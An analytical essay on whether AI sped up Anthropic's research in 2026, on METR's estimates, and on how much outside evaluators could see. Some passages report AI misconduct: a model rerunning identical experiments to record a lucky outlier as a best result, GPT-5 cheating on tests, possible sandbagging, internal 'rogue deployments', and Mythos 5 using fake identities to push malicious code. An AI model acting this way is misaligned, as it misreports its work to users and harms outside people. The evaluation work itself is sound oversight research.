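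Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to give outsiders some idea of the basis for the judgement. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program faster. After finishing the work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. In another, it wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some of them after asking the model to check its facts.

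The examples are more vivid than a survey result, and a reader can judge whether a competent junior researcher would make such mistakes. But Anthropic selected them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and it didn't report how often the model makes such mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged that showing others the basis for such a decision is "inherently difficult". An officer's impression of how research is going is much harder to check than the February survey, where METR could at least read the questions, count the answers and find the one that was missing.

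## Anthropic's August 2026 finding that its research had not doubled in speed

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague. By August it was asking whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's progress. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic answered that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. METR read that version and thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. In November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

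### From replacing a researcher to doubling progress

METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the case where research speeds up greatly but people still do some of the work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), adopted the same month, did cover this case, with a threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one.

Readers found that wording unclear, so in April Anthropic specified that the rate of AI progress had to double, not the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic called the update minor. It may not have changed what Anthropic had always meant, but the two interpretations lead to very different conclusions. The median participant in the February survey already reported doing twice as much work with Opus 4.6, so if the threshold referred to productivity, Anthropic could have crossed it before publishing its first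 risk report. Doubling the rate of AI progress was much further away. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would be only 1.75 times as fast.

The text in force in August took effect on 8 July. Under it, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, which requires all of the following:

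- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect.
- That rate is also twice the fastest one it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing or general productivity, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

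Anthropic illustrates doubling with a company that, in a normal year, triples the computing it uses to train models and triples the efficiency of its methods. Together these increase its "effective" computing ninefold. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, and effective computing would increase 81-fold (9 × 9).

Several words in this threshold leave room for judgement. "Expect" lets Anthropic declare the threshold met before it has measured a doubling. "Plausible" sets a low bar for attributing the acceleration to AI, although Anthropic also summarises the condition as acceleration for reasons that "likely" relate to automation. The threshold counts as met only if Anthropic *determines* that it is. Uncertainty about research speed now leaves the company below the threshold, whereas uncertainty about biology in 2025 was a reason for it to add safeguards.

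### The public and private versions

The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production software. Anthropic also had an internal system, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it.

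*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speed-up roughly 2 would have been more informative than calling it less than 2.

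The public statement's "not yet" was a fair single answer if the best estimate was just under 2 and probably too high. But readers could not tell from it whether Anthropic's estimate was 1.3 or 1.97, or that the company thought the true figure might be above 2. METR later put a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around a similar estimate. If the 1.97 figure was about as uncertain, it would by itself imply a slightly less than even chance that the true speed-up exceeded 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but probably not enough for most people to consider a doubling ruled out.

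In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold at the time. Both relied on the same data, so their disagreement is largely about the burden of proof. Anthropic's own private wording would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed under the "cannot rule out" rule it applied to biology in 2025.

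The public wording also described the present, while the threshold includes what Anthropic expects. A company that measures 1.97 and sees its models improving at research has some reason to expect to reach 2 soon. Anthropic could have answered that its estimate was too high or that the pace might slow, but either answer would have been a forecast, which is harder to defend in one line than a measurement below 2.

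Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, and at least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions. Technical staff chose the indicators and produced the estimate, but both approvers could see that the estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic might have passed 2. This case is better evidence than most of the earlier ones for the claim that leaders decide. It isn't public who chose the shorter wording for outsiders.

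### How to measure the speed of progress

A company needs a scale to measure whether progress has doubled. The main scale in the public debate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

An average of test scores would not work, because models take different tests and old tests become saturated. The index instead estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, roughly by assuming that:

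expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A much stronger model should score close to 100%, so measuring its ability precisely requires harder benchmarks.

Analysts then plot each model's ability against its date and fit one line to an earlier period and another to a recent one. The speed-up is the slope of the recent line divided by the slope of the earlier one. If the recent slope is 20 points a year, an earlier slope of 10.2 gives a ratio of 1.96, which is below Anthropic's threshold, while an earlier slope of 9.8 gives 2.04, which is above it.

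Those two baselines differ by 0.4 points a year, or about 0.6 points over the 19 months of METR's baseline (March 2024 to October 2025). Ordinary differences between models are much larger. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and points to gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal and public models with the same date. These may be different snapshots of the same underlying model. Including one snapshot instead of another could therefore move a ratio across the threshold.

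The choice of baseline period has a larger effect. Anthropic's policy calls for comparing the current rate with the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, which may be well above the average. If progress averaged 10 points a year but ran at 12 over some stretch of three generations, a current rate of 20 is 2 times the average but 1.67 times the fastest stretch. METR notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

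A single jump can also look like acceleration. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 10 all at once. Progress that year is 20 points, twice the normal rate, even if the next year brings only 10. This may have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, which was a big step up from the Opus models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace could explain the data from public models, but he thinks the newer internal models rule that out. dprkay prefers a mixture of a jump and a lasting acceleration, and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well.

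The last choice concerns the scale. The size of a point on the index doesn't matter as long as every point is the same size, because the unit cancels when one slope is divided by another. But whether a point at the top of the scale is as large as one at the bottom depends on what analysts assume about the difficulty of the tasks in each benchmark. Suppose the latest year's gain is 20 points under one assumption and 15 under another, while the earlier year's gain is 10 under both. The ratio is then 2 under the first assumption and 1.5 under the second, even though the models' answers are the same.

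### METR's November estimates

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises most of the figures below, and the last row is dprkay's:

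| Analysis of the index | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, progress since October 2025 against the earlier period | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to treat task difficulty, so it makes the estimate look more precise than it is. As Brinsa recounts, changing the assumption about difficulty alone can put the result anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The public data therefore can't show whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

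METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Only the first would be a reason to trust 1.4 more than 1.9.

Anthropic's published figures changed in the same few weeks. Mowshowitz reports that its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that a later card for one of its smaller Haiku models put it at about 1.7. He attributes the rise from 1.7 to METR's 1.9 to recent internal models. If so, even an outsider who made no mistakes would have got a lower number using the public models.

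METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the old rate. It based this only partly on the index. The evidence it found most informative was mostly private, and Anthropic redacted it. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the judgement, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

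The finding has some extra weight because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. However, the estimate applies to tasks with clear goals and answers that software or people can grade. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the estimate carries over to messier work. Anthropic's threshold is about capabilities as a whole, so if progress on open-ended work has been slower, the index overstates how close the company is to that threshold.

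### Was AI the cause?

Anthropic's policy counts a doubling only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic holds that nobody can say exactly how much of any speedup is due to AI. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its founders, made this point when METR published its conclusions, though he said many of them matched his own. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

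Staff estimates and counts of lines of code don't establish whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. In informal polls in October, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR considered this very loose evidence, and its own trial in 2025 had found that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

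In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks the figure of 12 is less absurd than it looks. She works backwards from a doubling of progress to how much help researchers must be getting. The example in Anthropic's policy illustrates her reasoning. Normal progress in that example is a factor of 9, with a factor of 3 from computing and a factor of 3 from better methods, so double progress is a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing still grows by a factor of 3, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company has to improve its methods three times as fast as before.

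Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of each, so researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the output with the same computing. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the required speedup is 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when people work through them faster. The model is rough, and Cotra says the answer could be well off, but it shows why Anthropic's April clarification made the threshold much harder to reach.

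The model also makes a weak assumption that computing for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing to test them. He uses a formula in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. After accounting for the growth in computing, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding about computing doesn't resolve this objection, because it concerns the computing used to train models, not the computing used for research.

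*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, raises a more basic objection in a comment added after METR's assessment came out. OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links that acceleration to reasoning models. Nobody credited it to AI assistants, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same one-time gain from reasoning models, arriving later.

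The objection fits what METR found about late 2025. METR thinks the causes then changed, and that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the faster pace. Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation.

nostalgebraist's comparison also affects the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained progress that "we've observed" without much help from AI, and it isn't clear whether this includes other companies' models. If it does, OpenAI's pace after 2024 may count. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI did, but nowhere near twice as fast, so on that reading Anthropic would be well below the threshold.

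Still, the difficulty of attributing the acceleration to AI is a weak reason to conclude that Anthropic remains below a threshold that requires only plausibility. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused 40% of the acceleration, many people would call that substantial. Anthropic would have a stronger case if it argued that its research had not doubled in speed.

### The November statement

In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment came out the same week. The next day, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the private evidence.

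In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra agrees that the company has met the threshold, but on the grounds that the doubling has probably happened. Anthropic has not conceded the doubling, so its November statement does not contradict what it told the public in August.

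Anthropic's reason is easier to defend. The best public estimate of the speedup is 1.9, the policy requires comparison with the fastest earlier period, and several reasonable analyses give much less than 2. But the threshold had included expectations since at least July. The private estimate was already close to 2 in the summer, so if the company's forecast changed between August and November, it would be useful to know which evidence changed it.

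### Would an earlier verdict have changed a safeguard?

Anthropic's May 2025 policy tied releases to safeguards, but the company dropped that kind of rule in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger that would stop training at a threshold unless the company could be certain of safety, and the new one as more flexible. If Anthropic had announced in August that its research speed had doubled, its policy would not have automatically stopped a release or training run.

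Anthropic lists safeguards next to this threshold. It plans ambitious security projects, complete logs of its important AI development work, which AI will search for problems, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better attempts to break its own protections. But these plans have their own schedules, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. An earlier verdict might have increased the pressure to finish the work, but it would not have added anything to the list.

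The recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone, are much stricter. Under them, a developer at this level should be able to argue that even the most capable states could not steal its model and use it to cause catastrophic harm, and that its own employees, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause such harm.

One commitment could in principle require Anthropic to delay development. It applies if Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google were releasing models of similar strength, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of such a lead in August.

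The verdict did affect whether outside review was required. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed this threshold, it must get outside review of risk reports that are significantly redacted. The company had no such obligation in August, but METR reviewed the section on automated research by agreement and published its findings twelve weeks after the report.

A compulsory review would have covered every section. Anthropic would have had to send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to its board and ask for public comments within 30 days. The public might then have learned by late September that the company's private estimate was close to 2. Under the November statement, the requirement applies to later reports. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

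If METR is right that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, the delay probably did no direct harm. But METR calls the threshold an early warning, which is supposed to give people time to prepare. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in the twelve weeks between its report and METR's review as it would previously have made in 24.

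## What outside evaluators could see, test and publish

Anthropic let METR read its private report, and METR would not otherwise have known that the company's public "not yet" rested on a private estimate just below 2. Outside evaluators rarely see that much. Readers of a published score can't tell which snapshots staff passed over or which pass marks they rejected. Outsiders can find such choices only if the company's terms let them look, and the terms METR worked under changed a great deal between April 2025 and November 2026.

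### Two tests of OpenAI's models

METR's test of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 was short and used only simple scaffolds. If outsiders get a much higher score in such a test than the company did, as METR had for an earlier Claude model on RE-Bench, the company may not have tried hard enough to elicit the model's abilities. But a low score from outsiders with little time proves no more than a low score from the company. METR's test also couldn't show how OpenAI chose its pass marks, which results it left out of the system card, or how its Safety Advisory Group interpreted the rest.

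METR saw more of GPT-5 that summer, including its written reasoning. METR used AI to review this reasoning, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). It found many cases of cheating, and the review helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Deliberate underperformance is hard to detect from final answers alone, because a model that is holding back may give the same wrong answer as one that can't do the task.

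The model's reasoning is good evidence only if the company hasn't trained that reasoning to look harmless. METR could not check every condition like this itself, so it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

The value of such a checklist depends on how likely the company would be to give the same answers if something were wrong. Suppose METR thought there was a 10% chance that its results were misleading. Suppose also that OpenAI would always give the assurances if the results were sound, and would give them 20% of the time if they were not, perhaps because its staff had missed the problem. The assurances would then reduce the chance that the results were misleading to about 2%:

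(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.022

If OpenAI would give the assurances whether or not they were true, the chance would stay at 10%. Written answers are probably more informative than that, because staff have a reason to check what they put in writing, and a false answer could embarrass the company later.

Readers can't judge this because the published report left out the checklist's exact wording. METR's Lucas Sato listed the wording among the redactions, along with longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. But the wording matters, because "Did you train the model on its reasoning at any stage?" is much harder to answer evasively than "Is there anything we should know?" OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after receiving the interim report,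 so it had little time to act on anything METR had found.

### Reviews that Anthropic could veto

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR mainly examined the company's argument that its models were safe, rather than testing the models from scratch.

The first review, by METR (2025), covered a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. METR warned that its own practices at the time would not be adequate if a developer tried to game the review. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR also described the redactions in the public version.

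Reviewers who see a developer's non-public material can find things that no test of the model would reveal. For example, METR could criticize the staff survey on Opus 4.6 only because it had read the questions. Anthropic also gave METR other non-public material for that review. But reviewers have to know what to ask. If staff had tried a stronger scaffold and left the result out of the report, METR might never have learned about it.

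METR did these reviews under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. The last review on the old terms came out on 20 October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed no conclusions while it reviewed their text.

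A company's veto over publication can mislead the public even if the company never uses it. Someone who finds three published reviews can't tell whether a fourth was blocked, and reviewers may soften their criticism to get it published. METR doesn't seem to have softened its criticism much. Its review of the February risk report called Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish its conclusion, and Anthropic let METR publish that.

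The terms of METR's main engagements differed in both access and control:

| Engagement | What METR worked from | Anthropic's or OpenAI's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, summer 2025 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers to the checklist | Published with redactions |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research | The report and other non-public material | Veto |
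| Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment | The internal report only | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Pace of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like that of employees | No veto, but redaction within preset categories |

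### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had much better access when it assessed how fast Anthropic's research was moving. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time over that period. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

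According to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The most useful items included the dates when each model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally date a model by its public release, which can distort their estimates of the pace of progress. Suppose two models are 20 index points apart and reached Anthropic's staff a year apart, but Anthropic held the second back from the public for three months longer than the first. Progress was then 20 points a year measured by the internal dates, but 16 measured by the release dates. If the earlier rate was 10 points a year, insiders would calculate a speed-up of 2 and outsiders 1.6. A company's release decisions can therefore make its research look slower than it is, and METR could use the internal dates to correct for this.

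METR could not check the scores themselves in the same way. According to Brinsa, it relied on Anthropic's records and conversations with staff. It never used the unreleased models and had not asked to. If Anthropic's staff had elicited more from recent models than from older ones, progress would look faster than it was, and METR would have had to detect this from the records rather than by rerunning the models. METR chose this approach partly because it had eleven weeks, and checking a trend would have meant retesting many models.

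Earlier in 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge. METR thanked the four companies for more access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had received before.

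Anthropic also kept some control over what the November assessment covered. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been dropped.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, which they did. METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

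Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. METR did not endorse the reasoning and warned that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

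Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Developers could use evidence about what has sped up research to speed up their own, and if they all did, people would have less time to prepare for the risks. But Anthropic also profits from keeping these details from competitors, and it alone decided what to redact. One way to reduce this conflict would be to let a second evaluator read everything METR read and publish whether it agrees. Readers would then no longer depend on a single team, and competitors would learn nothing more.

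A second opinion would be valuable here because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. METR's team had some of the same discretion as the staff they were assessing, since they chose which models to include and how to weigh the benchmark results against the private material. Not all of the team agreed with the main conclusion. Readers don't know whether those who disagreed thought the true speed-up was higher or lower, which would matter a lot in deciding whether the company had crossed a threshold at 2.

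Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't think readers should have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a careless or overly friendly one, and companies can more easily get away with hiring friendly evaluators.

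Cotra cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as an example of doing this fairly well. OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, and invited them back twice when the data turned out to be too limited. The investigators published an appendix on their methods, but not their prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the results about as well as she can, but nobody could say the same of the November assessment of Anthropic.

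### Moving into the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gives the terms. Six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides which findings belong in them.

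The strongest argument for this arrangement is that embedded evaluators can look for things nobody thought to give them. A reviewer who receives a finished report sees one pass mark, one scaffold and one way of counting attempts. Someone with an employee's access might also find the discarded versions, and could ask the people who ran them why they chose differently. An outsider would need that kind of evidence to tell whether another reasonable choice would have changed the verdict.

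Preparing records for outside evaluators exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search for incidents before the evaluators had begun their work. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had got into real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff discovered in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, that the search had missed some tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

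Short stays inside companies have also let outsiders try their own methods on internal systems instead of reading about the company's attempts. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and another from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises tested safeguards, not the models' abilities.

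The case against embedding is that evaluators become dependent on the company they are supposed to check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR doesn't have enough independence or staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

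For example, Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this conflict and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't share it. These precautions were sensible, but AI companies and their evaluators hire people with the same rare skills, so more cases like this are likely.

Money seems to be a smaller problem than access. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it has little need for Anthropic's fees. But only Anthropic can give it access to Anthropic's internal data, and METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A team that uses Anthropic's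 offices, computers and internal tools also depends on the company operationally, although Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally.

Six people could also read only a small fraction of the transcripts. After Anthropic found the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. If each of the six read 100 every working day, together they would read about 150,000 a year, or 0.03% of the total. Anthropic's first automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would take the team about 61 years to read. The company used Claude to review them, and embedded evaluators would also need AI to review that many. They would have to decide which model to trust with the search, what to tell it to look for and how many of its answers to check by hand.

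Gyges is most persuasive about evaluators' authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, as it plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence.

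Gyges also writes that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That goes too far, because in November METR told the public that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold in July, when the company's own report had placed it below that threshold. An evaluator without legal powers can still embarrass a company, as long as the company lets it publish. But Anthropic may change the terms when a finding would be most damaging, and METR could do little more than say that the terms had changed.

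Giving outside evaluators wider access also gives attackers another target, so a company that shares its most valuable research has to trust the evaluators' security as well as their judgement. METR had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026: attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

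### Government institutes, SecureBio and the promised auditors

Government institutes have had a more hands-on role. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately allowed. The institute could choose the set-up and see what the model would do without the protections customers encounter. The American CAISI had likewise put GPT-5.3-Codex to work on real software and got results that OpenAI's fixed puzzles could not have produced.

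Bot Mutiny reports that during the British test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, including using fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code. Outside evaluators who control the set-up can rerun such a scenario with different instructions to see whether the model had misunderstood its situation, something they couldn't do with only a company's account of the test.

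Outside evaluators also make mistakes when setting up tests. One evaluation partner built the tests behind all four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected Claude to the real internet. So companies can reasonably ask outside evaluators to explain their methods, just as evaluators ask companies to.

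SecureBio has a different advantage: it wrote one of the tests companies use. When it asked o3 and o1 to pick all the right answers to its virology questions instead of just one, it found a difference that OpenAI's scoring had hidden. It didn't need OpenAI's internal records to do this. But a publicly available model may refuse questions about dangerous biology, so to measure its full ability, an outsider still needs the company to supply a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators it is working with, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. It is less clear how much of METR's access they share.

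More outside evaluators are likely to be involved soon. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with what Anthropic describes as "independent external auditors or evaluators". The commitments are voluntary, and that wording lets each company choose between auditors and evaluators.

Whether a company hires an auditor or an evaluator matters a great deal, because an auditor might check only whether the company followed its own procedures. OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.2-Codex would probably have passed that check. An auditor would have to calculate from the results to discover that three runs separated that model from the next one on the decisive test. It would also have to run the model to find out whether better elicitation would have eliminated that difference.

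### Can outsiders run the tests again?

An outsider needs the same model snapshot, tasks and scoring rule to repeat a company's test properly. To learn whether the company tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, the outsider must also be free to change the prompts and scaffold, allow more attempts and train the model further. No arrangement that companies have made public clearly offers all of this.

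Some companies give outside evaluators much of the access they need. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It tested Sol with its own tasks and scaffold rather than OpenAI's, so it could publish three scores, each using a different rule for handling cheating. But when an outsider uses its own test and gets a different result from the company's, it can't easily tell whether the tasks, the scaffold or the scoring caused the difference. Readers had the same problem with the two RE-Bench scores in 2025.

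Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. She also said that a weaker model with better software around it could outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss what a complete agent can do, but testing whole agents is still expensive.

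METR's team at Anthropic may be the best placed to check whether such choices change a verdict. If its access really resembles that of the company's own risk assessors, it could rerun a test that a model narrowly failed, using a stronger scaffold or asking for a version of the model trained on a few correct answers. It could then report whether the verdict had changed, even if Anthropic redacted the details of the test. Anthropic promised access and publication in its announcement, but METR hasn't yet published such a rerun.

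Outsiders have the most freedom when a company publishes a model's weights. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss. METR reviewed the experiments OpenAI used to assess the model's risks, and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's response. Anyone with enough computing power can train gpt-oss further and check whether OpenAI's staff underestimated its risks. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, publishing the weights would create the danger the tests are meant to detect. Outsiders can therefore do the same work on such a model only on the company's terms, or on terms a government sets for both.
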